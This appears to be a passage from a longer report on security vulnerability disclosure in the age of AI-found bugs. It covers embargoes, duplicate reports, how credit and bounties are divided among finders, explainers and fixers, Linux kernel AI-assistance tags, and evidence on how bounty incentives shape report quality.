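A small hint can help others find the same flaw, as an incident involving PHP, the programming language behind many websites, shows. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes flaws that could let attackers run code on web servers. The security company Calif reported the first on 11 August 2026. Another company, Wiz, followed on 24 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on 18 September. During the embargo, one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. Dan Lorenc, who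 runs the software company Chainguard, said his team used an AI model to find the same bugs that night.

The embargo then failed. The CVE numbers leaked on 20 October, and PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack. The next morning, Chainguard shipped the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Lorenc said attacks had already begun, but the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, said its team had found no working public exploit.

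Both sides of the kernel debate could cite this case. Three groups found the flaws within six weeks, and each additional finder made a leak more likely, so the secret was fragile. But it had lasted more than two months, and Chainguard's team found the flaws only after someone told them roughly where to look, which is a much weaker hint than a public report gives attackers.

Bagnall pointed out that language models make it easier to turn a public fix into an attack, which makes it more important for everyone to update at once. He thought the right policy might depend on how people install the software. Some of his colleagues seem to spend their whole working week planning OpenStack upgrades, but their own computers update curl automatically. A few days' warning would therefore be much more useful for OpenStack than for curl.

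ROI AI raised two more problems. It was already using language models to search public bug reports and code reviews for sensitive details that careless engineers had left there, and attackers can do the same. OpenStack had also made one of ROI AI's reports public, and ROI AI said it would not have sent the report if it had known this would happen. A rule that saves maintainers time could therefore discourage some reports.

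The kernel developers have since changed what they publish. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the new rules. The fix for an AI-found bug goes to the public lists with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug, while the report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers. Fixes posted publicly are checked better, because several teams run automatic tests on whatever people post to the lists. Other reporters can also see that someone has dealt with the bug.

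This is a reasonable compromise for a project that can merge a fix within days. The public then learns of the flaw and its fix together. The compromise doesn't help users who take weeks to install an update, and withholding the reproducer may not delay an attacker for long if their AI model writes attacks as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

### Can duplicates show which flaws are urgent?

ROI AI also argued that duplicates are a good sign of which flaws to fix first. This makes sense whether or not duplicates are common, since a flaw that several people have found is probably easy for attackers to find too.

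Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example are easy and 50 are hard, and each team has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each of the ten teams still finds 30 flaws on average. A flaw that at least three teams report is almost certainly easy, and an attacker with similar tools would have about a 47% chance of finding it. The chance is about 11% for a flaw that only one team reports.

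Duplicates may also be a sign that a report is true. According to Bagnall, Samba's invalid reports were all invalid in different ways, so two people rarely made the same false claim. But two reports from the same model are weaker confirmation than two from people who worked separately, because the model could repeat its own mistake.

A count of reports doesn't measure how much damage a flaw could do, though, and some of the most dangerous flaws may be hard to find. Counting also takes work, because somebody has to identify which reports describe the same flaw. A second report might move the flaw up the list of fixes. By the fifth, the maintainers already know that the flaw is easy to find, but they still have to answer the reporter.

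## Who deserves the credit: the first to report, to explain or to fix?

When several people work on the same flaw, each can be first at something different. Suppose that on Monday, A's fuzzer finds an image that crashes an image library. A doesn't know why it crashes, and sends the maintainers only the image and the sanitizer's log. B has been reading the library's code all week and doesn't know about A's report. On Thursday, B writes that the row calculation overflows and that a crafted image could let an attacker run code. On Friday, C, one of the library's two volunteer maintainers, writes the patch.

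A was the first to report the flaw, B the first to explain it and C the first to fix it. Existing rules would reward them very differently:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty for the first valid report | The whole bounty | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mozilla's 48-hour window | The whole bounty | Nothing, about a day too late | Nothing |
| HackerOne's reputation points | 7 | Usually 2 | None |
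| The Linux kernel's custom | Named as the reporter | Named only if C chooses | Named as the author of the fix |
| A fully completed CVE entry | Finder and reporter | Analyst | Remediation developer |

Only the CVE entry has a place for all three, and it involves no money.

### The case for the first report

Rewarding A is easy because the maintainers can open the picture, see the library crash and check the time on the e-mail. A hasn't offered any reasoning for them to judge.

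Crediting a report that has no explanation may also protect users sooner. C could have started work on Monday, three days before B wrote. If A could earn nothing without an explanation, A might have kept the crash private while trying to explain it, or given up.

A crash report can sometimes lead to a fix without explaining the flaw. C knows the library well, and might see in A's log that the library reserved only four bytes for a row of a billion pixels and realize at once that the multiplication had overflowed. C could then fix the flaw within the hour, but a rule that rewarded only explanations would give A no credit.

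But the first-report rule is easy to game. In the cxxfilt experiment, nine bugs produced crashes with 595 different stack hashes. Someone who sent one crash per hash would probably be the first to report nearly all nine bugs, but would leave the maintainers to work out which reports mattered. Paying once per root cause limits the payout, but sending the extra reports takes almost no effort.

The rule also works badly when a duplicate shows that a flaw is much more dangerous than the first report suggested. Suppose the maintainers take A's crash for a nuisance and put it at the end of a three-month queue. Then B's report shows that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and C fixes it the next day. B's report brought the fix forward by almost three months, but B gets nothing because the report is a duplicate. If the bounty depends on the flaw's final severity, A also collects a large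 payment for a danger that only B noticed. Some programmes, including Google's, have made exceptions for duplicates that add new information or prompt the company to act.

Credit can't be measured reliably by how much later the fix would have come without each person. By that measure, B deserves most of the credit in the queue example, and A deserves at most three days' worth in the original one, because B would have written on Thursday anyway. But nobody can be sure what would have happened. The measure also fails when two people send the same report on the same morning. Removing either report alone would not have delayed the fix, so neither person would deserve any credit, although the maintainers needed one of the two reports.

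### The case for the explanation

B did much of the work that takes curl's maintainers the longest, which is working out what the problem is and whether it is a vulnerability. A's report left that work to the two volunteers. B's explanation can also be useful beyond this crash, because once the volunteers know about the multiplication, they can look for the same mistake elsewhere in the library.

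They do have to check that B is right, though. Rewarding explanations would attract more made-up ones like those in the SQLite advisories, because a model can write one in seconds. Asking for a reproducer helps, but a real crash can still come with a wrong explanation.

It is also unclear how deep an explanation has to go. B blames the multiplication. Someone else could point out that the library never limits the width, or that it is written in a language that lets programs write outside their own memory. All three explanations are true. C only needs to know about the multiplication to write Friday's patch, but a maintainer planning a rewrite might learn more from the explanation about the language.

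Crediting whoever first explains a flaw in public can also penalise discretion. Around the beginning of May 2026, Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes for a Linux vulnerability called Copy Fail were insufficient, and shared a patch the same day. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) recounts that Kim followed the usual procedure for Linux networking code, which is to fix the bug quietly in public and explain the danger only to a closed list of security engineers. Someone else noticed the change, worked out what it meant and announced it. That person would have received the credit instead of Kim, who had kept quiet to protect users.

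### The case for the fix

Users are safe only once they have C's patch. On the oss-security mailing list in April 2026, Lucas Holt asked people who publish flaws found with AI to have the AI write a possible patch too. "Don't just drop work on a random person", Holt wrote. In their *coding assistants* guide, the Linux kernel developers now similarly recommend writing the fix in the same AI session that found the bug, because the model still has its earlier reasoning available. The reporter should then test the fix and state what they could not do, so in effect the developers would like A to do all three jobs.

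Judging people by their fixes is also a problem, because a patch shows little about the work that led to it. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) measured more than 18,000 changes to the Linux kernel that fixed published vulnerabilities. (Claude models did the analysis and wrote nearly all of the text under Beale's direction.) The median fix changed seven lines, whether the bug was less than a year old or more than four years old. Flaws overlooked for years typically needed no more code to fix than recent ones, so the size of C's patch wouldn't show how hard the flaw was to find or understand.

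A patch sometimes needs further fixes, too. For every 100 kernel fixes from 2018 to 2023, developers wrote about eight follow-up fixes within two years. If the programme paid C the whole bounty on Friday, it would sometimes be paying for a patch that somebody else later had to fix. It could wait to see whether the patch held, but two years is a long time to wait for a bounty. Paying per patch would give people a reason to split one repair into several.

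The biggest problem with crediting whoever fixes a flaw first is that maintainers would nearly always get the credit, because they know the code and decide which changes to accept. People who are good at finding flaws but don't know the project would have little reason to report them if they could earn credit only by getting a patch accepted.

### Can they share it?

A programme could divide the bounty equally among everyone who reports the flaw. If $1,000 is available, A and B get $500 each. But if B persuades eight friends to send the same report, there are ten reporters, and B's group collects $900.

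A member of Google's bounty staff, writing in a personal capacity, worked through ways to prevent this. One is to halve everybody's share each time another report arrives, so two reporters get $500 each and three get $250 each. If B brings in one friend, the two of them together get $500, the same as B would have had alone. With eight friends, the group gets less than $18.

Honest reporters also lose most of their reward. If five people find the flaw independently, each gets $62.50, and the company pays only $312.50 in total. A lottery for the combined sum would offer a larger prize but wouldn't change anyone's expected payment. Paying part of the money at once would spare reporters the wait until duplicates stop arriving, but it would raise the cost of the programme. The Google employee concluded that splitting wasn't worth the trouble, and preferred to pay good researchers before they start.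 Google does this through research grants, which, according to *Duplicates*, it awards even when the researcher finds no vulnerabilities.

All of this concerns people who did the same work. A, B and C did different work, so a programme could pay once for reporting a reproducible failure, once for explaining its cause and danger, and once for fixing it. Fake reporters wouldn't increase the total, because the programme would pay for each step only once. If A explained the crash from a second account, A would simply earn the payment for the explanation.

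It is hard to decide how much credit each step deserves. A fixed division might give 40% to the report, 40% to the explanation and 20% to the fix. That gives the reporter too little if the crash alone led to the fix, and the explainer too little if the maintainers would otherwise have left the flaw in a queue for three months. A triager could set the shares case by case, but would spend more time on each report and have to defend the decision to all three people.

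Public credit is easier to share than money because it doesn't come out of a fixed budget, so the maintainers can thank B without paying A less.

### Nine kinds of credit in a CVE entry

The CVE Program defines nine roles that an entry can credit. Besides the finder, reporter, analyst, remediation developer and tool, there are four that most acknowledgements leave out:

- a coordinator, who helps to manage the response
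- a remediation reviewer, who checks whether the fix is effective and complete
- a remediation verifier, who tests the vulnerability or the fix
- a sponsor, who supports the work.

If the second volunteer reviewed C's patch, A confirmed that it worked, and a company paid for A's computing time, the entry could credit all three contributions.

Still, the analyst role doesn't quite fit B. The CVE Program defines an analyst as someone who validates the vulnerability "to ensure accuracy or severity", which covers B's judgment of the danger but not clearly B's discovery of the cause. None of the other roles covers that discovery better. The tool role is for tools that helped to discover or identify the flaw, so it fits A's fuzzer but not an AI model that wrote C's patch.

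A CVE entry can also name people without giving their roles. If it lists only one person, that person may have done everything, or whoever filled in the entry may have left others out. Counting the names in CVE entries is therefore a poor way to measure who does the work.

ROI AI, the reporter who argued against making AI-found flaws public, suggested that maintainers who didn't want to give reporters CVE credit could bundle several issues into one entry. That would make the CVE catalogue less useful, because users could no longer tell from an entry's number which flaw they had fixed.

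### Tags for bots and AI in the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers record credit in the fix itself, in short lines called tags, and they can credit bots this way too. Syzbot, a Google system that continuously fuzzes the kernel, puts a unique email address in each report for developers to copy into the "Reported-by" line of the fix. The bot can then match the fix to the report and close the report. Besides giving credit, the line saves someone from tracking the fix by hand, which is a good reason to include it.

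Automated reporters have become prominent. Beale looked at the thirty reporters credited most often in kernel fixes between April and September 2026. They included automated systems as well as security research groups, and twenty-five of the thirty had no credited report in the previous year.

The kernel's tag for AI help was much less successful. From January 2026, contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line that named the AI tool and the model. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, counted how many of the 14,251 changes in the April release carried this tag and two older ones:

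| Tag | Meaning | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed-by | Someone reviewed the change | 54% |
| Tested-by | Someone tested it | 9.4% |
| Assisted-by | An AI or other coding tool helped | 0.2% |

The last figure represents 31 changes. Corbet noted that many contributors were leaving the tag out when they should have added it.

Contributors had little reason to add a line disclosing their use of AI. A "Reviewed-by" line gives a reviewer public recognition, but disclosing AI use may count against a contributor. Kernel maintainers may give tool-assisted work lower priority or reject it without a detailed review, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

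The developers also disagreed about the tag's purpose. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, because naming the model gave free advertising to software companies. The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, since not everyone followed it and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that the project should get people to follow it.

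Another developer asked how much help was enough to need the tag, and listed seven levels, from a model writing the whole patch to the programmer learning something useful from the AI summary above a Google search. This developer would definitely use the tag when a model had written the patch, but had not been using it when a model helped debug or reproduce a problem and a person wrote the fix. In that case, the model has done A's or B's kind of work, but the record names only C.

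Use of the tag grew, and by the autumn about 10% of the changes in a development cycle carried it. But the maintainers thought actual AI use was far more widespread and that the tag was not a reliable sign of it, so they removed it from their guidance on 13 October. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but prefer to read it in the cover letter, the message that introduces the patch, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The blog's author objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether a defect came from AI-written code. The objection is fair, but a record that omitted most AI use could not have settled that reliably either.

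The kernel developers have been more consistent about responsibility. The original rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bar AI agents from signing off on changes and require a person to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

### Do maintainers still owe reporters any credit?

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda argues that the old reason for crediting people like A has disappeared. He maintains open-source software professionally and used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go.

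Valsorda sees ordinary bug reports as gifts that maintainers are free to ignore. Vulnerability reports were an exception because the reporter offered a rare insight and kept it secret until the maintainers had a fix. In return, the maintainers owed the reporter prompt attention and credit. Language models are now as good as almost any security researcher at finding vulnerabilities, and both maintainers and attackers can run them, so the insight is no longer scarce and secrecy matters much less. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and Valsorda doesn't think outsiders can help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them.

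Valsorda found this conclusion uncomfortable. Valsorda had argued days earlier that curl's month without vulnerability reports went too far, but could no longer explain why answering reports was the best way to protect users.

Other developers disagreed in online discussions of the essay. Some said a critical flaw does the same damage however easy it was to find. Others thought good reporters had earned their credit by showing the danger and explaining it clearly, which had always been the valuable part, rather than by finding the flaw. Several wondered whether the change was temporary, since after developers fix the easy flaws, the rest may again take unusual skill to find.

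Valsorda's argument is most convincing about A. If the volunteers could have found the same crash by leaving a free tool running overnight, A gave them no rare insight. But A still deserves thanks for running the tool when they hadn't, just as a person who returns a lost wallet deserves thanks even if the next passer-by would have returned it too. Rare insights still exist. Bagnall estimates that about two thirds of Samba's valid security bugs had only one reporter.

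The argument is much weaker against B, whose report helps with the task that Valsorda considers hard. The volunteers can run a working attack without trusting whoever wrote it, as the curl team could with Luna Tong's, even though they can't simply trust a stranger's explanation.

C's contribution may also be becoming less scarce. Beale counted the fixes that first-time contributors made to kernel code more than six months old, and found 258 in the last quarter of 2025 and 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026. BPF, which runs small programs safely inside the kernel, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

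Reviewing and testing have not kept up with the fixes. Between April and September 2026, there were three times as many fixes to older kernel code as a year before, but only 50% more people reviewing them. The share of fixes with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%. (Some people review and test without adding a tag, so the true shares are higher.) If credit should go to whoever does the scarcest work, more of it should go to reviewers and testers, who don't appear in the story of A, B and C.

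### What theories of scientific priority suggest

Scientists have fought for centuries over who was first. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is because scientists are expected to give their findings away, and recognition for being first is nearly all they get to keep. When someone else claims that recognition, they and their allies feel that this is unjust. Vanity could not fully explain the disputes, because friends and colleagues with nothing to gain often joined in.

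This describes A well, who gave the picture library's maintainers a useful file for free. Thanking A in the release notes takes one line. The description also suggests that better rules won't end the disputes, since B will feel cheated too. Merton noted that the desire for priority tempts some scientists into fraud, and that others used to deposit sealed, dated notes with academies to prove when they had made a discovery. The fingerprints Anthropic publishes for its findings serve a similar purpose.

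Merton later argued that independent discovery is normal. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes 264 cases, which he studied with Elinor Barber, of two or more people making the same discovery. The physicist Lord Kelvin had at least 32 findings that someone else also made. Merton still considered Kelvin important, because it took many other scientists to match his work. Similarly, the maintainers could have managed without any one of A's reports, but if A was the first to report fifty flaws, it would have taken many other people to replace A. A long record of valid reports is therefore better evidence of someone's value than being first to report a single flaw.

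In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defends rewarding only the first discoverer. He treats rewards as a way to distribute researchers among competing approaches. If a second success would add little benefit, rewarding only the first makes sense because it gives researchers a reason to avoid approaches that will probably be beaten.

Paying only the first finder also encourages people to look for neglected flaws, which is better for users. Suppose ten people search for the same flaw, and each has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%, so each has roughly a 9% chance of being first. Anyone who left to search alone for an equally difficult flaw would have a 20% chance of being first, which makes the neglected flaw more than twice as attractive. If programmes paid every finder, the two choices would be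 equally attractive.

This argument supports paying A and not paying for a bare duplicate, but it doesn't justify paying B nothing, because B's report added a great deal to A's. It also assumes that searchers have some idea what the others are doing, and the daily duplicate reports of Linux kernel flaws suggest that many don't.

Thomas Kuhn's account of oxygen, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is closer to the story of A and B. The Swedish chemist Carl Scheele prepared the gas early but published too late to influence the others. Joseph Priestley also collected it, and in 1774 took it for nitrous oxide (laughing gas). The next year he decided it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning things released. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded it was a distinct gas and one of the two main components of air.

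Kuhn thought it was a mistake to look for a single discoverer of oxygen or an exact date of discovery. Such a discovery requires noticing that something exists and understanding what it is, which can take years and involve several people. Even Lavoisier was partly wrong about oxygen, since he believed for the rest of his life that it made acids acidic.

On this view, A and B discovered the flaw together between Monday and Thursday, without ever speaking to each other. A is like Priestley, who collected the gas but didn't explain it correctly. If A had left the crash in a log for a month and someone else had reported it, A would be more like Scheele, and a CVE entry could name A as the finder and the other person as the reporter. B can deserve a share of the credit like Lavoisier's even if part of B's explanation later proves wrong. Kuhn's account gives C no part in the discovery, but a vulnerability,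 unlike oxygen, is something people want to get rid of.

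## Do rewards for finding discourage deep analysis?

In the picture library, the researcher who explained the overflow got no bounty because someone else had submitted an unexplained crash three days earlier. Researchers who expect that outcome might stop explaining flaws and just submit crashes. Two simple calculations show when that would make financial sense.

### When is a report worth sending?

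A reporter who cares only about money should send a report if the chance of payment times the bounty is greater than the cost of preparing the report. With p for the chance, B for the bounty and c for the cost, the condition is:

pB > c

Suppose the bounty is $500. A researcher who spends $200 worth of time on a report needs a better than 40% chance of payment to expect a profit. If a model produces the report for $1, the chance only needs to be above 0.2%.

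Triagers have more checking to do when a smaller share of reports earns the bounty. They check two and a half reports for each bounty paid if 40% of reports earn one, and 500 if only 0.2% do. At an hour per report, the lower rate would mean about 500 hours of checking for each $500 bounty. Reporters have no reason to think about that time because someone else does the checking.

We can use the same condition to work out when analysis is profitable. Suppose $200 of analysis raises the chance of earning a $500 bounty from 20% to 70%. That adds $250 to the expected payment, $50 more than the analysis costs. If the researcher instead spent the $200 on 200 more raw reports, and only 2% of them earned the bounty, they would bring in $2,000. Unless the programme limits or penalises weak reports, the researcher would earn far more by submitting raw reports.

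This reasoning leaves out pride, curiosity and reputation. It also assumes a fixed bounty, although most programmes pay more for severe flaws. A researcher who shows that a crash lets an attacker run code may raise both the payment and the chance of getting it. Researchers are therefore most tempted to skip the analysis where the payment barely depends on it.

### How long can a researcher afford to wait?

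Analysis also takes time, and a rival may report the flaw first. If rivals report it at a constant average rate of r per day, the chance that nobody reports it during T days of analysis is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718.

| Rate of rival reports | Chance of still being first after a week | Payment needed to make the week worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a day (one in 100 days) | 93% | 7% more |
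| 0.1 a day (one in ten days) | 50% | Twice as much |

The last column accounts only for the risk of losing priority, and the researcher would also want compensation for the week's work. Few explanations double a bounty, so at the higher rate a sensible researcher reports the flaw at once.

For many flaws the lower rate may be closer to the truth. Bagnall thought that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one reporter. If each bug stayed unfixed for a month after the first report, the rate would be about 0.014 a day, and a finder who spent a week on analysis would keep priority 91% of the time. But the month is a guess, and the rate varies a lot between flaws because those that are easy to find have many more rival finders.

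AI also speeds up the analysis. If it makes rival reports ten times as frequent but cuts a week's analysis to 17 hours, the chance of still being first remains 93%, because that chance depends only on the rate of rival reports, r, multiplied by the analysis time, T. The chance falls only for work that AI has not made faster, such as finding out how customers actually install a program.

Researchers can also avoid the race by reporting immediately and adding the analysis later, as Google's bounty staff advise. Triagers then receive a finding without that analysis, and the researcher continues only if there is something left to gain. So the race should make first reports earlier and less detailed, but it doesn't necessarily reduce total analysis.

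### Rushed proteins

The most careful measurements of rushing come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of these structures with several quality scores for each. One is resolution, the finest detail the experiment could detect, which scientists can't improve by writing a more persuasive paper.

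Hill and Stein expected the most promising proteins to attract the most competitors and therefore the hastiest work. They estimated each protein's potential from what scientists knew before they started, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it, and used this to predict how many citations the structure would get. They then compared proteins near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The promising ones:

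- were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be part of a race
- took over two months less to complete
- had quality scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.7 standard deviations means about three quarters of the unpromising structures were better than the typical promising one.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the complexity of the proteins, since important ones might be harder to work with, but this made little difference to the results. They also looked at structural genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job is to cover many kinds of protein. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker in their work. If difficulty explained the link, it should have been just as strong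 for them.

Hill and Stein found a similar effect in a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Those who believed they had more worked faster and did fewer quality checks. The respondents came from several fields, so the effect is probably not limited to protein research.

Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3–6.6 billion in total since 1971.

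Like these scientists, bounty hunters can't see how far their rivals have got and are rewarded for being first. Losing is worse for bounty hunters, who usually get nothing for a duplicate. In an earlier paper on these scientists' field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

But a biologist has to finish a structure before publishing it, while a bounty hunter can report a crash and keep working. Poor work is also easier to improve in software, because maintainers who have a reproducer can start from the crash instead of searching for the flaw again. People rush only if they think they have competition, and some bug reporters doubt that they do. Rushing probably harms vulnerability reports too, but we can't estimate how much from the figures for proteins.

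Learning that someone else reported a flaw first can also put people off reporting. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts by Mysk, a team of researchers who reported a macOS bug to Apple in October 2025. The team had what it called "lengthy discussions explaining the bug", but after five months Apple said the report was a duplicate, and later that it would pay no bounty. Mysk has announced it will no longer submit bugs through Apple's programme.

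Mysk found it hard to believe that someone else had reported such an old bug at about the same time. Independent discoveries are common, so Apple may well have been right, but Mysk had no way to check. This is only one side of a single dispute, but a company that lets a researcher explain a bug at length and then pays nothing shouldn't expect another long explanation.

### Google triples its top reward

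Bigger prizes do not always lead to hastier work. Reports to Google's main bounty programme got better after it raised its rewards in July 2024. It increased the maximum payment for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Rewards had hardly moved since 2013.

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Their data covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers and excluded anything that came from research grants or special events.

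| | Per month before | Per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% |

The third row comes closest to measuring depth, because Google's reviewers give that label to outstanding reports. They gave it 27 times in the 18 months before the change and 28 times in the six months after. Reported flaws in the most sensitive systems rose from about one every three months to more than three a month, while the share of flaws in middling targets fell by half. The increase in rewards seems to have moved effort from middling targets to difficult ones.

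Two other Google programmes, whose published rewards did not change, had no significant increase in any type of flaw. The evidence that higher payments caused the change is fairly good for the most sensitive systems, where the number of flaws found jumped when payments rose. It is weaker for the total, which might have grown anyway.

The money didn't noticeably change how many new people submitted reports each month, but a small group of the newcomers were unusually productive. Existing participants also contributed a larger share of the flaws in sensitive systems and of the exceptional reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that bounty programmes have two kinds of participants. Professionals live partly on bounties and go where the pay is best. Most participants, though, come across a flaw while using a product and will report it if the payment is worth the effort.

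These results can be reconciled with the protein study, because the researchers had good reason to be thorough. Google's reviewers can adjust a payment for the quality of the report, so a hasty report may earn less. Few people could find flaws in the most sensitive systems in 2024, so those who could were probably under little pressure to rush.

All six members of the team were at Google, they used its private data, and Google's reviewers decided which reports were exceptional. The study also counts only vulnerabilities that passed triage, so it can't show whether worthless reports also increased. The team deliberately ended the study period at the end of 2024, before AI tools became popular with bounty hunters.

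At that time, writing a convincing report still took hours, which kept many people out. If a report cost $1 to produce, the old top reward of $31,337 would justify sending one with a 0.003% chance of payment. Tripling the reward lowers that to 0.001%, which hardly matters, since almost any guess was worth sending before. For the same reason, a company can't stop cheap reports with moderate cuts to its bounties. Even abolishing bounties may not stop them, as the curl team discovered.

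### Are researchers moving to harder problems?

HackerOne's figures for 2026 also suggest that AI has not driven people away from difficult work. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Kara Sprague, gives some results from its annual survey of researchers:

- 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties
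- 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category
- 85% were actively building their AI skills.

A business logic flaw is a weakness in a company's process, such as a refund procedure that lets a customer collect twice. Each line of code may do what its author intended, so finding the flaw requires knowing what the business meant to happen. Sprague says AI is less reliable at this than at finding familiar types of bugs. If she is right, automation has pushed people towards work that needs more understanding.

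The survey is weak evidence for that. HackerOne, which makes its money by selling access to human researchers, both ran and published it. Sprague doesn't say how many people answered or how HackerOne chose them. Researchers who gave up because of AI were probably less likely to take part. Respondents also described which bugs they look for, not how thoroughly they explain them. Someone could use an agent to find a complex flaw and paste the agent's explanation into the report without reading it.

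Sprague also says that payments to researchers rose by 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and rose faster in the third quarter. This kind of figure is more reliable, because a company knows what it paid. But HackerOne had announced in the spring that submissions were up by 76%. If both figures applied to the same months, the average payment per submission would have fallen by about 28% (1.26 ÷ 1.76 = 0.72). This is a rough estimate, because the periods don't match exactly. Some of the extra money may also have paid for flaws in AI products, which more programmes now cover.

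A lower average payment fits Sprague's forecast that routine findings will earn less. It doesn't show how pay changed for the people who do the deepest work. Some of them may be earning much more while thousands of newcomers earn almost nothing.

### Did slop hide a serious Mac flaw from Apple?

In August 2026, slop seemed to have buried the kind of report that programmes want. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) described a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, with an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000. The headline of TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) said the flaw "got lost in the noise".

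Both articles were based on a *Financial Times* story about Bynario, a security start-up with seven employees that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), the company had sent Apple five reports that year when it reached a limit and could not submit the serious one. Apple's system had refused to accept the report, so staff had not overlooked it among the slop.

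The limit, which Apple introduced in June, caps the number of new reports one researcher can have open, and anyone who reaches it has to wait 30 days. In a statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, Apple blamed the growing volume of AI-generated submissions and said researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time". It is unclear whether Bynario had asked for an increase. Apple contacted Bynario because of the newspaper's reporting and began reviewing the company's findings.

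It is also uncertain which flaw the limit blocked. TechSpot identifies it as CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in Screen Sharing, the feature that lets someone control a Mac from another computer, but Apple fixed that flaw on 27 July, about a week before the articles appeared. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* notes that Apple credited Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, and two other researchers. If this was the blocked flaw, the limit delayed Bynario's report but did not prevent a fix.

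9to5Mac, however, describes the blocked attack as still under review in August, which suggests a different flaw. On 6 August, Apple released an emergency update for a second Screen Sharing flaw, which could let an attacker connect without a valid password. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026) credits Pesoli for that one too. It may have been the flaw Bynario couldn't report, but the dates alone don't prove it. If it was, a delay would certainly have mattered. By 12 August, Dutch authorities were reporting that attackers had used the flaw to take over Macs and mine cryptocurrency, according to Fitzl's *Inside the screensharingd bugs*.

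A third Screen Sharing flaw shows what can go wrong when nobody works out the full impact of a bug. Pedro Vilaça, an experienced Mac researcher, had found a way in that required no user name or password, and had not told Apple. The July update closed it anyway. Vilaça believes it was closed by a fix for a problem that Apple had described as a denial of service, meaning that an attacker could only stop the feature from working. If so, Apple's description understated the danger, and some users may have put off installing an update that protected them from a complete takeover.

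Vilaça then published a demonstration and complained loudly that Apple's notes had missed the real danger. Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* suggests that this probably sent other researchers back to the same code, where they found the flaw that Apple fixed in August. This account is partly a guess, but a plausible one. Vilaça's explanation of a flaw that Apple had already fixed may have led researchers to a new one, but a programme that pays only for new flaws gives nobody a financial reason to write such an explanation.

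### Will bounties start to pay for checked findings?

Pesoli has also argued that the market will solve part of this problem. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) expect AI to make suspected flaws cheap, which would make well-documented findings more important by comparison. Two of the three work for Bynario, which uses AI to find flaws and would benefit if companies accepted this argument.

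They divide the work into generating suspected flaws, checking them, showing their impact, preparing a fix with tests, and getting it through the maintainers' review. They then calculate the cost per real vulnerability, since a suspected flaw is worth little by itself.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws at $2 each, and 100 are real. People earn $100 an hour. They need half an hour to check each suspicion, four hours to prepare each fix, and two hours to review it. (The example leaves out the cost of showing impact.)

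| Work | Total cost | Cost per real vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Generating suspicions | $2,000 | $20 |
| Checking them | $50,000 | $500 |
| Preparing fixes and tests | $40,000 | $400 |
| Maintainers' review | $20,000 | $200 |
| All of it | $112,000 | $1,120 |

Making the model free would cut the cost per vulnerability by less than 2%, while better evidence that halved checking time would cut it by 22%. A company that wants fixed software should therefore pay much more for good evidence than for another thousand suspected flaws.

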